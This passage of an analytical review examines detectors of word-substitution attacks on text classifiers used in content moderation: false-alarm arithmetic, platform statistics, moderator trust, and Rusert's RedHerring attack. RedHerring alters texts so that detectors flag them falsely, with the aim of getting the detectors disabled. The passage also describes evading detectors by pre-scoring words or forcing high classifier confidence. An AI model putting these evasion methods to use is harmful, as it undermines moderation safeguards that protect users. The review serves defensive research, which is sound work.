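GradMask is the clearest counterexample. It ranks words by gradient and masks only one or two of them, yet it caught between 90.6% and 100% of the adversarial texts in the table above. Later in their paper, Zhu and colleagues accept that gradients find the words the attack changed, but object that GradMask causes false alarms when it masks several words of a clean text. GradMask's F1 dropped as they masked more words, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or rose. The false-alarm problem is a better argument for RTD-Guard than label shift, and it does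 not depend on which label the defender uses.

### What "no adversarial data" means

Zhu and colleagues say that RTD-Guard needs no adversarial data. This is true of the discriminator, which they use exactly as Clark and colleagues trained it. But the detector also has two settings, k and τ, and Zhu and colleagues choose τ using a validation set.

Whether that requires adversarial texts depends on the goal. A site that wants a false alarm rate of 10% can score a sample of clean posts and set τ so that one in ten exceeds it, much as Mozes and colleagues chose the second threshold of FGWS. A site that wants the best F1 must also know how attacked posts score. Comparing values of k by detection performance, as Zhu and colleagues did across datasets and attacks, requires those scores too.

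In their overview of detectors, Yoo and colleagues list DISP as needing adversarial texts for both training and validation, FGWS for validation only, and RDE for neither. RTD-Guard, like RDE, needs no adversarial texts if a site accepts k = 5 and sets τ from clean texts. If the site tunes either setting on adversarial texts, RTD-Guard needs them for validation, as FGWS does.

With the default threshold of 0.09, a site would not even need the clean sample, but it would not know its false alarm rate. The detection rates in the table cannot be used to estimate it, because they all assume a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of exactly 10%.

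### Unusual writing that nobody has attacked

The discriminator's scores reflect how out of place a word looks, not why. One of the attacked news items contained "#39;", a leftover code for an apostrophe, and RTD-Guard masked the "#" and the ";" as well as pieces of the altered words. Names, slang and a second-language writer's word choices could also receive high scores. RTD-Guard always masks the five most suspicious tokens, even in ordinary texts.

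RTD-Guard flags a text only if the classifier's confidence changes, so an odd word alone is not enough. Zhu and colleagues argue that this keeps clean texts from being flagged, because their least natural tokens are usually names, rare terms or connecting words that matter little for the label. This is plausible for film and restaurant reviews but less certain for news topics, where the name of an athlete or a company may be the best clue to the label.

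Casual posts could be even harder for RTD-Guard. In the invented post "ur trash at this lol ily", "lol" and "ily" (I love you) show that the writer is joking, but they may look unnatural to a model trained mostly on edited text and web pages. If RTD-Guard masked them and left "trash", a hate speech filter's confidence that the post is harmless might fall sharply, and the moderator would receive a false alarm. News items and reviews contain little language like this, so a false alarm rate measured on them may underestimate the rate on a social network.

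Zhu and colleagues name language as the main limitation. ELECTRA was trained on English text, so they warn that RTD-Guard may fail on other languages or on posts that mix several. *XLM-E* (2021) applies replaced token detection to many languages, which might provide a suitable discriminator, but they did not test one.

The RTD-Guard experiments also did not include an attacker who knows about the detector. Anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attacker could score each candidate word with the same discriminator and reject those that look replaced. The attacker would then have fewer words to choose from, but how much this would weaken the attack is unknown.

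## How many flags a moderator would receive

Most of the tests described so far used equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary texts, but adversarial texts would be much rarer on a website. So most flags there could be wrong even if the detector worked as well as it did in the tests.

### A queue of one million posts

Suppose 1,000,000 posts pass a website's classifier and go to a detector, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are adversarial. If the detector is FGWS and flags posts at the rates Mozes and colleagues measured for PWWS attacks on IMDb film reviews, it would correctly flag 764 of the adversarial posts (76.4%) and wrongly flag 92,907 of the 999,000 clean posts (9.3%).

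Precision is therefore 764 / 93,671, or 0.8%. Moderators would read about 123 flagged posts for every adversarial one they found, and another 236 adversarial posts would go online without review. Assuming each flag takes 30 seconds to check, the whole queue would take 781 hours, and a moderator would find roughly one adversarial post per hour.

At a base rate of 1%, FGWS would produce 7,640 correct flags and 92,070 false ones, and precision would rise to 7.7%. The number of false flags hardly changes because almost all posts are clean in both cases.

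The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a),

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × d/a.

For FGWS, d/a is 76.4 / 9.3, or about 8.2, so a flag multiplies the odds that a post is adversarial by that amount. A flag is useful evidence, but it only raises odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 122.

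Half the flags are correct when these odds equal 1, which requires a false alarm rate of d × π/(1 − π). At a base rate of 0.1%, this is about 0.08%, or one false alarm for every 1,300 clean posts. The measured rate of 9.3% is about 120 times higher. This table gives the results for several base rates:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | False alarm rate at which half the flags are correct |
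|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 76 | 92,991 | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 764 | 92,907 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7,640 | 92,070 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 382,000 | 46,500 | 89.1% | 76.4% |

A higher detection rate would do little to improve precision. If 1,000 of every million posts were adversarial, a detector that caught all of them with a false alarm rate of 10% would produce 1,000 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, which is still a precision of only about 1%. Many comparisons between RDE, WDR and RTD-Guard fixed the false alarm rate at 10%. At that rate, about 99 of every 100 flags a moderator received would be false, even with the best of the three.

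### How realistic the assumptions are

The detection and false alarm rates come from film reviews, and the base rates are assumptions. Slang and names both caused false alarms in FGWS. Social media posts contain more of them than IMDb reviews do and are also shorter, so the FGWS false alarm rate on posts could well be higher than 9.3%.

Figures for other kinds of unwanted content give a rough idea of plausible base rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%. Posts that someone has reworded with an automated attack and that the classifier has misclassified would probably be a small part of one such category. A base rate of 0.1% may therefore be too high for an ordinary day, and 1% seems plausible only during a coordinated campaign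 or on a site that attracts many attackers.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

On a balanced test set, FGWS's rates give an accuracy of about 84% and a precision of 89%. In the queue with a base rate of 0.1%, accuracy rises to 91% while precision falls to 0.8%. Accuracy rises because FGWS classifies clean texts correctly more often than adversarial ones, and nearly all the texts in this queue are clean. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

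Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same effect in classifiers for toxic comments. They trained a BERT classifier on Wikipedia discussions, where 9.6% of the comments were toxic, and tested it on comments from news sites, where only about 2.5% were. Its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, but its AUC, which measures how well it separates toxic comments from harmless ones, fell from 97.3% to 78.0%. Labelling every news comment harmless would have been about 97.5% accurate.

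AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but a high AUC can also hide an unmanageable number of false alarms. AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and a moderator could tolerate only those below 0.1%, a thousandth of that range. A detector could miss every adversarial text at those tolerable rates and still have an AUC above 99%.

### Testing at very low false alarm rates

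The lowest false alarm limit in the FGWS paper is 1%. Mozes and colleagues conclude from their results at limits of 1% and 5% that FGWS could be useful "without creating an excessive burden of false positives". In the queue of a million posts, a false alarm rate of 1% means 9,990 false flags. Precision would then be 8.3% at the highest detection rate they measured on IMDb at either limit (90.0%) and 3.3% at the lowest (33.6%). Both are much higher than 0.8%, but whether the burden is excessive depends on how many moderators the site has.

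Testing for a false alarm rate as low as 0.08% takes more clean texts than most studies use. If a detector flags none of *n* clean texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Rusert used 1,000 unmodified texts for most datasets, so zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below 0.3%. At 0.3%, 20% of the texts FGWS flagged would be adversarial, if it kept its detection rate of 76.4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% would take about 3,900 clean texts with no false alarms.

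Setting the threshold is just as difficult. Mozes and colleagues used 1,000 IMDb reviews for validation, and 0.08% of these is less than one review, so the threshold would depend on the highest-scoring clean review. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.08% would flag about 20 of the 25,000 reviews in the full IMDb test set, which is enough for a rough estimate.

A website can run the detector on as many of its own posts as it likes. The share flagged is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate, even if nobody knows which posts are adversarial. Measuring the detection rate at such a strict threshold is harder because the site would need attacked texts similar to those its users write.

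### The scale of real platforms

The social network Bluesky (2026) reports that its users created 1.41 billion posts in 2025 and submitted 9.97 million reports, each of which a human moderator reviews. Its automated systems flagged another 2.54 million potential violations. If FGWS had checked every post and wrongly flagged 9.3% of them, it would have produced about 131 million false flags, 13 times the number of user reports. At 30 seconds per flag, checking them all would take about 374 people working eight hours every day of the year. (This is an upper estimate, since some posts contain no text and a classifier might have blocked others.)

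A false alarm rate of 0.08% would reduce the number of false flags to about 1.1 million. With a base rate of 0.1%, there would be a similar number of correct flags. The total, about 2.2 million, would be nearly as many as Bluesky's automated systems produced for all other purposes. Bluesky similarly calculates that a 1% error rate in its image and video checks would mean up to 5,000 mistakes a day, based on half a million posts containing images or video per day.

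Large platforms are also relying less on human reviewers. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to a Social Media Today article on the company's latest EU report. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already does half of Meta's content review and will do a larger share by the end of the year. With fewer moderators, a platform can check fewer of an attack detector's flags. Attackers also gain more from fooling a classifier when more decisions are automated.

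Published error rates use different denominators. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. This is close to a false alarm rate because it is a share of all content rather than of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of all content in the same quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. If both figures were at their upper limits, one removal in ten would have been a mistake.

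TikTok instead reports a measure close to precision. Another article in Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. To match that at a base rate of 0.1% and its current detection rate, FGWS would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002%, or one in 53,000 clean posts.

### Whether platforms use attack detectors

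Rusert assumes that a website runs a detector on posts that pass its classifier, but names no site that does. Recent platform reports do not show whether any site runs one. Bluesky lists rules of thumb, pattern matching, databases of known illegal images and machine learning models trained for moderation, but does not describe any of these as a detector of word substitutions. Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes first transparency report on EU hate speech removal* mentions image recognition, audio matching and text reviews, and Meta refers only to "more advanced AI systems".

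These descriptions are too general to rule out an attack detector, and a platform might keep one secret because publishing the details would help attackers evade it. Rules that require more disclosure may help a little. The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems among the figures that platforms in the EU have to publish, but readers could learn little about one component from a single rate for the whole system.

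Bluesky's report also suggests that word substitution attacks may have fewer targets than researchers assume. The company says it concentrates automation on spam networks and similar behaviour, and that moderators decide most cases of harassment and hate speech. In 2025 it applied the label "intolerant" about 60,000 times, almost always by hand. Rewording a post to fool a program achieves little if a person makes the decision, unless it also keeps the post from reaching that person. But Bluesky checks list titles and replies for toxicity automatically, and an attacker could try to evade those checks.

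### Sending uncertain posts to moderators

A site could also choose posts for review by how unsure the classifier is. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with the common practice of sending moderators the posts that look most toxic. If p is the probability that a post is toxic, the common method ranks posts by p, while theirs ranks them by

u = p(1 − p).

This score peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The classifier's decision is final for every post that the moderators have no time to read.

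The study measures how well a method uses the moderators' time by its review efficiency, the share of reviewed posts that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong. If moderators review a share α of all posts and always decide correctly, the accuracy of the whole system is

accuracy with review = accuracy of the classifier + α × review efficiency.

For example, suppose a classifier is 92% accurate and moderators review 10% of all posts. If the classifier was wrong about 40% of the reviewed posts, correcting those errors raises accuracy by 0.10 × 40%, or four points, to 96%.

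Ranking comments by uncertainty increased review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The AUC of the whole system rose by only about one point, but on the Wikipedia comments this was a larger gain than any change to the classifier produced. When moderators could review a large share of the comments, ranking by toxicity became more efficient because the classifier mislabelled more harmless comments than toxic ones, though ranking by uncertainty still gave the whole system a higher AUC. The moderators were simulated and never made mistakes, so the experiments did not test the effects of fatigue or disagreement.

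By the same formula, moderators working through the FGWS queue would review 9.4% of all posts with an efficiency of 0.8%, which would raise the accuracy of the whole system by less than 0.1 points. This estimate, like precision, may understate how useful the flags are to a site, because it counts every flag on a clean post as wasted. Detectors such as FGWS and UAPAD tend to flag texts near the decision boundary, where classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Some of the 92,907 false flags would therefore lead a moderator to a hateful post that the classifier had missed without any attack.

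Reviewing uncertain posts might also catch some attacks without a detector, since many attacks stop while the classifier is still unsure. The reworded insult "You are a heinous human", which the imagined filter labelled harmless with 60% confidence, has an uncertainty score of 0.24, while a post labelled harmless with 95% confidence scores 0.05. This check needs no extra query or second model. It would miss an attacker who keeps replacing words until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Kivlichan and colleagues used ordinary comments, so their results do not show how many attacks the method would catch. If a site already reviews uncertain posts, a detector helps only by finding attacks that this review misses.

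### What a site could do with a flag

The consequences of a mistake depend on what happens to a flagged post. Blocking flagged posts automatically would require no moderators, but in the example above it would block 92,907 clean posts to stop 764 adversarial ones. Many of the people whose clean posts were blocked would presumably appeal. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. People tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation in general, but it shows how much work wrong decisions can cause.

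Rusert proposes sending each flagged post to a moderator. A false alarm then takes up the moderator's time, and delays the post if the site holds it until someone has read it. TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act on user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. A similar delay for 9.3% of all clean posts would be hard to accept on a site where people expect to have a conversation. If the site leaves flagged posts online in the meantime, readers see the harmful ones until a moderator reaches them. Either way, an adversarial post that the detector misses goes online just as it would without a detector.

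A site could instead use the detector to order an existing queue, such as posts that users have reported. This adds no posts to the queue, so a false alarm only moves one post ahead of others that may be more urgent. Adversarial posts are probably also more common among reported posts. If 5% of reported posts were adversarial and FGWS's rates stayed the same, 30% of its flags would be correct. But the detector would not find attacks that nobody had reported. Ordering the queue also requires a score for each post. Most of the detectors provide one, but Rusert notes that UAPAD gives only a verdict.

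Some detectors could also show the moderator which words look suspicious. FGWS identifies the words it replaced, and WDR, GPS and RTD-Guard identify words that affected the classifier when removed or that look out of place. RDE and UAPAD score the text as a whole, so they can't highlight individual words. Highlighting would help most when a substitution had made the post hard to understand, because the moderator could guess the original word. It would help little with "You are a heinous human", which is plainly an insult whether or not anyone changed it.

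Wrong highlights could distract the moderator from the rest of the post. RTD-Guard masks five tokens in every text, so it would highlight five even if an attacker had changed only one word or none. In a clean post, these might include a name and some slang, which a moderator could wrongly find suspicious. Highlighting would not shorten the queue, though it could reduce the time needed for each post.

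### What frequent false alarms do to people

Rusert warns that moderators may lose trust in a detector that is often wrong, including when an attacker deliberately causes its false alarms. Research on other warning systems suggests this concern is reasonable. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. People then trust the alarm less and respond more slowly and less often, an effect known as the cry wolf phenomenon.

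One false alarm may be enough to change people's behaviour. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* reports an experiment in which drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. At the third event, drivers whose first two warnings had been correct moved over more quickly than those who had already had a false alarm. There was no measurable difference between drivers who had had one false alarm and those who had had two.

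*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator experiments in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which the response was about the same. The evidence therefore does not establish a false alarm rate at which people stop paying attention.

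A driver can ignore a warning, but a moderator has to decide on each flagged post, so a moderator who lost trust in the detector would more likely approve posts hastily. The queue with a base rate of 0.1% would encourage this, because if the clean posts were all harmless, a moderator who approved every flagged post without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. All 764 adversarial posts that the detector had caught would then go online.

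Telling moderators how often the detector is wrong might help, or it might make them even less attentive. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), participants looked for mines in sonar images, first without help and then with an automated recognition system that had a lower or a higher false alarm rate. The researchers told only one of two groups about the change in the rate. A similar experiment with flagged posts could measure how many adversarial texts moderators approve when the detector's precision is 50%, 10% or 1%.

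## A test of deliberately caused false alarms: RedHerring

The false alarms described so far were accidental. Rusert tested whether someone could cause them on purpose, using a program called RedHerring. The program alters a text so that the detector flags it, but the classifier still labels it correctly and its meaning stays the same for a reader. A moderator who opens the flagged text finds a correct label and may conclude that the detector made a mistake.

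The plan fails if the alteration also misleads the classifier, because the flag is then a useful warning. It also fails if the meaning changes, since the moderator might blame the classifier or decide that the detector was right. In Rusert's example, a detector keeps catching a spammer's disguised posts. The spammer could send many harmless posts that trigger the detector until the company disables it or pays for a new one. Ordinary word substitution attacks might then work again.

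### How the test worked

Rusert ran RedHerring against FGWS, WDR and UAPAD on AG News, IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, using up to 1,000 texts per dataset and three classifiers for each. Rusert also tested a fourth classifier, T5, but only on Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, and only with FGWS and WDR because UAPAD does not work with T5. The detectors used the same settings as in Rusert's earlier tests, including the UAPAD weight that had worked best for each classifier.

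RedHerring could query both the classifier and the detector and receive their scores, but few attackers would have that much access. A website has no reason to show users its detector's output, and someone whose post was flagged might notice only that it took longer to appear.

### How often the detectors raised a flag

None of the texts in this test counts as attacked, so a detector's accuracy is the share of texts that it leaves unflagged. Compared with the unmodified texts, average accuracy fell by 38.7 points for WDR, 62.3 for FGWS and 39.0 for UAPAD. (These averages come from the main results table. Parts of the study's prose give slightly lower figures for FGWS and UAPAD.)

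The following table shows the share of texts flagged before and after RedHerring altered them, averaged over the three classifiers:

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 13.0% → 39.5% | 16.7% → 65.1% | 12.7% → 58.0% |
| IMDb | 13.8% → 34.2% | 10.8% → 82.0% | 23.2% → 43.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.0% → 87.5% | 16.1% → 86.2% | 24.9% → 73.9% |
| SST-2 | 37.1% → 91.6% | 25.5% → 85.2% | 32.8% → 74.1% |

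The three detectors generally lost the most accuracy on short texts. Their average accuracy fell by 57.5 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 51.8 on SST-2, compared with 40.0 on AG News and 37.3 on IMDb. Rusert explains that a small change makes up a larger share of a short text. FGWS was an exception, as its largest fall, 71.2 points, was on the long IMDb reviews.

A separate table in the study, headed "false positive rates", mostly repeats the falls in accuracy. For FGWS with the ALBERT classifier on AG News, it gives 50.4%, which is the fall in accuracy from 81.9% to 31.5%. The false positive rate therefore rose from 18.1% to 68.5%, so the table makes the detectors look better than they were.

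Another table counts the texts that the detector flagged and the classifier labelled correctly, but some of its figures cannot be right. For UAPAD with DistilBERT on IMDb, it lists 604 such texts, but UAPAD's accuracy there was 49.3%, so it flagged at most 507 of 1,000 texts. The accuracy figures are safer to use because they are consistent across several tables.

### Why FGWS did worst

Rusert suggests that FGWS was the most vulnerable because it replaces only rare words and leaves common words in the altered text unchanged. This explanation would account for missed attacks better than false flags. If FGWS replaces nothing, the two versions it compares are identical, so the classifier's confidence does not change and FGWS cannot flag the text.

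The threshold is a more likely cause. In these tests, FGWS flagged a text when confidence fell by more than five percentage points, and many unmodified texts may already have been close to that threshold. A higher threshold would probably have made FGWS harder to trigger, but FGWS would also have missed more real attacks.

UAPAD's smaller falls do not necessarily mean that it is more robust. Rusert says it was harder to attack because it returns only a verdict, which left RedHerring to work with an approximate score. WDR may have benefited from Rusert's one-hour limit on the attacks, because it queries the classifier once per word, which makes each attempt slow. Its smallest fall was on IMDb, where the texts are longest. But UAPAD needs only two queries per text and also had its smallest fall there, so the time limit is at best part of the explanation.

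### What happened to the classifiers

The classifiers became more accurate on the altered texts, by an average of 3.0 points when the target was WDR and nearly 8 points when it was FGWS or UAPAD, because RedHerring requires the classifier to label the altered text correctly. The weak DistilBERT classifier on SST-2 gained the most, rising from 55.7% to 84.9% accuracy.

The average for WDR may be too low because of a copying error. On SST-2, all three classifiers have exactly the same accuracy after the alterations as before, although accuracy rose in every other test.

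Rusert also tried a version of the program that attacked only the detector and ignored the classifier's label. On AG News and Rotten Tomatoes, it lowered the detectors' accuracy by about as much as RedHerring did, but it also lowered classifier accuracy by 4 to 6 points, whereas RedHerring raised it. Keeping the label correct therefore seems to weaken the attack on the detectors very little.

The study claims that newer and stronger classifiers would make the attack easier, and cites its T5 results as confirmation. With T5, WDR's accuracy fell by an average of 68.4 points and FGWS's by 76.3. But T5 was no more accurate than RoBERTa on the unmodified reviews, and with RoBERTa the falls were 60 to 77 points on the same two datasets. The T5 results show that RedHerring works with a classifier that generates its label as text, but they provide little evidence about whether a stronger classifier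 helps the attacker.

### Three annotators and 120 texts

Rusert also tested how people respond to these flags. Three annotators each read 40 RedHerring texts, 40 texts altered by PWWS and 40 unmodified texts. They saw the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, then decided whether someone had modified the text to make the classifier give the wrong label. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the PWWS texts and 87% of the unmodified ones.

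According to the study, these figures come from a majority vote on each text. But 41% of 40 texts is 16.4, which is not a whole number. All three percentages would fit 49, 80 and 104 agreements out of the 120 individual judgements of each kind.

The annotators often disagreed with each other too. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

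A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators would agree on half the texts by chance, a kappa of 0.31 means they agreed on about 65%.

The 26-point gap between RedHerring and PWWS is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there were only 40 texts of each kind. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 47 points, treating each text as one independent observation. It does not account for the possibility that three other people might have judged the texts differently.

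The question also made annotators more likely to disagree with the detector. RedHerring modifies texts, but not to make the classifier wrong, so the right answer was "no", and the classifier's correct label was a strong hint. Rusert does not state whether the detector flagged all 40 texts. If it did, it is surprising that people still believed the flag in two cases out of five.

The study describes its result as a lack of trust, but it measured whether annotators agreed with individual verdicts. A person can reject one flag and still take the next one seriously. The instructions also told the annotators twice that the detector could make mistakes, so they had reason to doubt it from the start. To measure a loss of trust, an experiment would have to show people a series of false flags and then check whether they dismissed more of the correct ones. Rusert's annotators saw each kind of text,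 but the study does not report whether their answers changed over time.

### Are these flags false?

RedHerring altered all of these texts, so whether flagging them is a mistake depends on which of the two meanings of "attacked" is used. If any altered text counts as attacked, FGWS correctly flagged 68.5% of the AG News texts in the example above, and the attack made it look more accurate. If the change must also have fooled the classifier, all of those flags were false alarms.

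The main tests of RDE and GPS give some support to the second meaning because they leave out failed attacks, though omitting these texts is not the same as counting them as clean. When Yoo and colleagues did include failed attacks, they counted them as texts that RDE should flag. By that rule, a detector should also flag RedHerring's texts.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* offers a way around the dispute, based on image classifiers that can refuse to label an image. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that earlier studies treated refusing any altered image as a valid decision with no cost. They argue that refusing a slightly altered image does have a cost if the classifier could have labelled it correctly, because a person may have to step in. One of their formulas for this cost is

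cost = (1 − r/ε)^t,

where r is the size of the alteration, ε is the largest alteration considered, and t controls how quickly the cost falls. With t = 1, refusing an unaltered image costs 1, and refusing one altered by a tenth of the maximum costs 0.9.

The difference can be large. Chen and colleagues describe a classifier of handwritten digits that refused only 1.82% of unaltered images. A test on those images alone would not have revealed that, for 99.3% of them, the classifier also refused some version with an alteration no larger than a twentieth of the maximum.

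The same reasoning applies to moderation. Reading a flagged post takes the same time whether or not a program has altered it, and if the label was already correct, the moderator has nothing to fix. RedHerring's flags therefore take up moderators' time unnecessarily under either definition of "attacked". They may still have some value, since a burst of altered posts from one account could reveal that someone is testing the detector, but a moderator who sees one post at a time would be unlikely to notice.

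The size of an alteration is harder to measure in text than in images. Rusert used BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in two texts. The altered texts scored between 90 and 98 on AG News, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and about 80 on SST-2, where a small change affects more of the text. These scores suggest that the alterations were modest, but the meaning may still have changed, because one word can change the force of a sentence without changing most of the vectors.

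Detectors of AI-written text have a similar weakness. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested such detectors with alterations to both human and machine text. One alteration, invisible to readers, led detectors to flag up to 98% of human documents as machine-written. These flags are plainly false, with no problem of definition, because a document that a person wrote is still human writing after a small edit. The same detectors would have looked better in a test on machine text alone. As with RedHerring, the false alarms were concentrated in short texts.

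### Would the altered posts reach a moderator?

In Rusert's main example, a moderator begins to doubt the detector after it flags a post that the classifier correctly labelled as hate speech. As the first section noted, this example does not fit the sequence the study assumes, in which the site may already have rejected such a post.

Even on a site that sends blocked posts to a moderator for confirmation, the extra flag would waste little time, because the moderator has to look at the post anyway.

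The spam example fits the assumed sequence better. The classifier lets the harmless posts through, the detector sends them to a moderator, and the moderator approves them. The site would also find it hard to punish the sender, because the posts break no content rule.

The tests do not separate these two situations. They use news items and film reviews, and any correct label counts as a success. In a test that matched the assumed sequence, all the texts would have the label that lets a post through. The detector could do better or worse in such a test.

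An attacker would also need many posts to change what moderators see. In the earlier example of a million posts, FGWS already raised about 93,000 false flags. If someone added 10,000 altered posts and FGWS flagged them at the 78.4% rate that Rusert measured for RoBERTa on IMDb, this would add 7,840 flags, an increase of about 8%. The moderators might not notice, because nearly all the flags they saw were already false. RedHerring would do more damage to a detector with very few ordinary false alarms, because people might otherwise trust it.

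### The confidence check

Rusert proposes a simple defence that uses the classifier's confidence. If the detector flags a text but the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off, C, the site ignores the flag. The check never adds a flag, and with C = 1 it changes nothing.

Ordinary attacks usually leave the classifier with low confidence in its label, but RedHerring can cause a false alarm without lowering confidence in the correct label. If the detector flags a text that the classifier labels with 98% confidence, RedHerring is therefore more likely to have caused the flag.

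Rusert tested the check on AG News with FGWS and WDR. (UAPAD was excluded because it returns no detection score, although the check as described needs only the detector's verdict and the classifier's confidence.) The comparison used RedHerring texts and 1,000 texts that PWWS had altered and the classifier had mislabelled. A cut-off of about 0.9 gave the best compromise. For FGWS, accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. For every 1,000 texts of each kind, the flags were:

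| | RedHerring texts flagged | PWWS texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS alone | 651 | 968 |
| FGWS with the check | 174 | 889 |

The check removes 477 unwanted flags but also 79 correct ones, about one for every six unwanted flags. That may be worthwhile for a site with too few moderators, but it more than triples the number of missed attacks, from 32 to 111. WDR improved slightly less because RedHerring had affected it less.

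The check might also reduce ordinary false alarms, though the study does not measure this. One of the clean film reviews that FGWS wrongly flagged in its original tests had a confidence of 99.4%, so the check would have removed that flag. Another had a confidence of 83.6%, so its flag would have stayed.

Results could be worse on short reviews than on AG News. Rusert prints five altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the classifier's confidence in the right label ranges from 58% to 95%. A cut-off of 90% would remove the flags from only three of them.

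### Attackers who make the classifier confident

An attacker can defeat the check by continuing to alter a text until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label, as in the test by Yoo and colleagues. FGWS performed well on such texts, but a site using the check with a threshold of 0.9 would ignore all of FGWS's flags on them.

*ADDMU* (2022) suggests that such texts can be hard to detect. In its tests, RDE and one other detector did worse than random guessing on adversarial texts far from the decision boundary, and the texts they caught tended to be close to it. The paper concludes that these detectors recognise uncertain classifications rather than attacks. Human judges found little loss of quality in the texts.

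Confidence scores have similar limits against other kinds of manipulation. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) finds that these scores often distinguish texts containing hidden instructions to the classifier from ordinary texts, but cannot be relied on to stop them.

The check also makes a detector less useful to a site that already sends every text with a confidence of 90% or less to moderators. Only flags on those texts remain after the check, so the detector would flag no additional texts. It could only help moderators decide which ones to read first.

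### Retraining WDR

Rusert also tried to teach WDR to ignore the altered texts, by training its small classifier on RedHerring examples from Rotten Tomatoes. RedHerring then attacked the retrained detector, using 500 new reviews. These are the accuracies before and after retraining:

| Classifier | On PWWS and unmodified texts | On new RedHerring texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.1% → 75.1% | 11.0% → 16.4% |
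| ALBERT | 55.5% → 60.1% | 2.8% → 11.6% |
| T5 | 75.7% → 73.2% | 4.0% → 12.4% |

Retraining WDR raised its accuracy on RedHerring texts by 5.4 to 8.8 points, but it still flagged at least 83% of them. Retraining also made WDR slightly worse at its normal task with two of the three classifiers.

This test was harder than the one for the confidence check, because RedHerring could adapt to the retrained detector. The texts used to test the check came from attacks on the detector alone. A version of RedHerring that accounted for the check might reduce the check's benefit, so the 82.6% figure is best read as the result against an attacker who does not know about the check.

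Rusert presented the study at a conference in November 2025, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by late 2026. The study's stated limitations include the small number of detectors and the similarity of most of the classifiers. It did not test RDE, GPS or RTD-Guard, so it is unknown how easily someone could deliberately cause false alarms in them.

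## Human readers and real posts

RedHerring and almost all the other attacks used to test detectors are programs that alter reviews and news items. But moderators read posts that people wrote, and some of those people disguise their words by hand. A detector that works well on machine-made substitutions may not work on substitutions made by hand. Its usefulness also depends on what moderators notice in an altered text, because they decide what happens to a flagged post.

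### People as attackers

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could mislead a classifier under the same rules as a program. They gave 43 crowdworkers four IMDb reviews each and asked them to change the classifier's label by replacing individual words. The workers could not add or delete words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Technical errors made two submissions unusable, leaving 170 reviews.

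After every change, a web page showed the workers a RoBERTa classifier's new confidence. It also coloured each word by how much the confidence changed when that word was removed, so the workers had much the same information as an attack uses when it deletes one word at a time.

Participants changed the label of 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round without the rules about meaning and grammar. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment of every version. One attack, SememePSO, replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning.

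| Attacker | Label changed | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of reviews for which an attacker fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. People kept the sentiment in 58% of the texts that changed the classifier's label and 90% of those that didn't. Many of their successes probably came from changing what the review said, in which case the new label was arguably correct.

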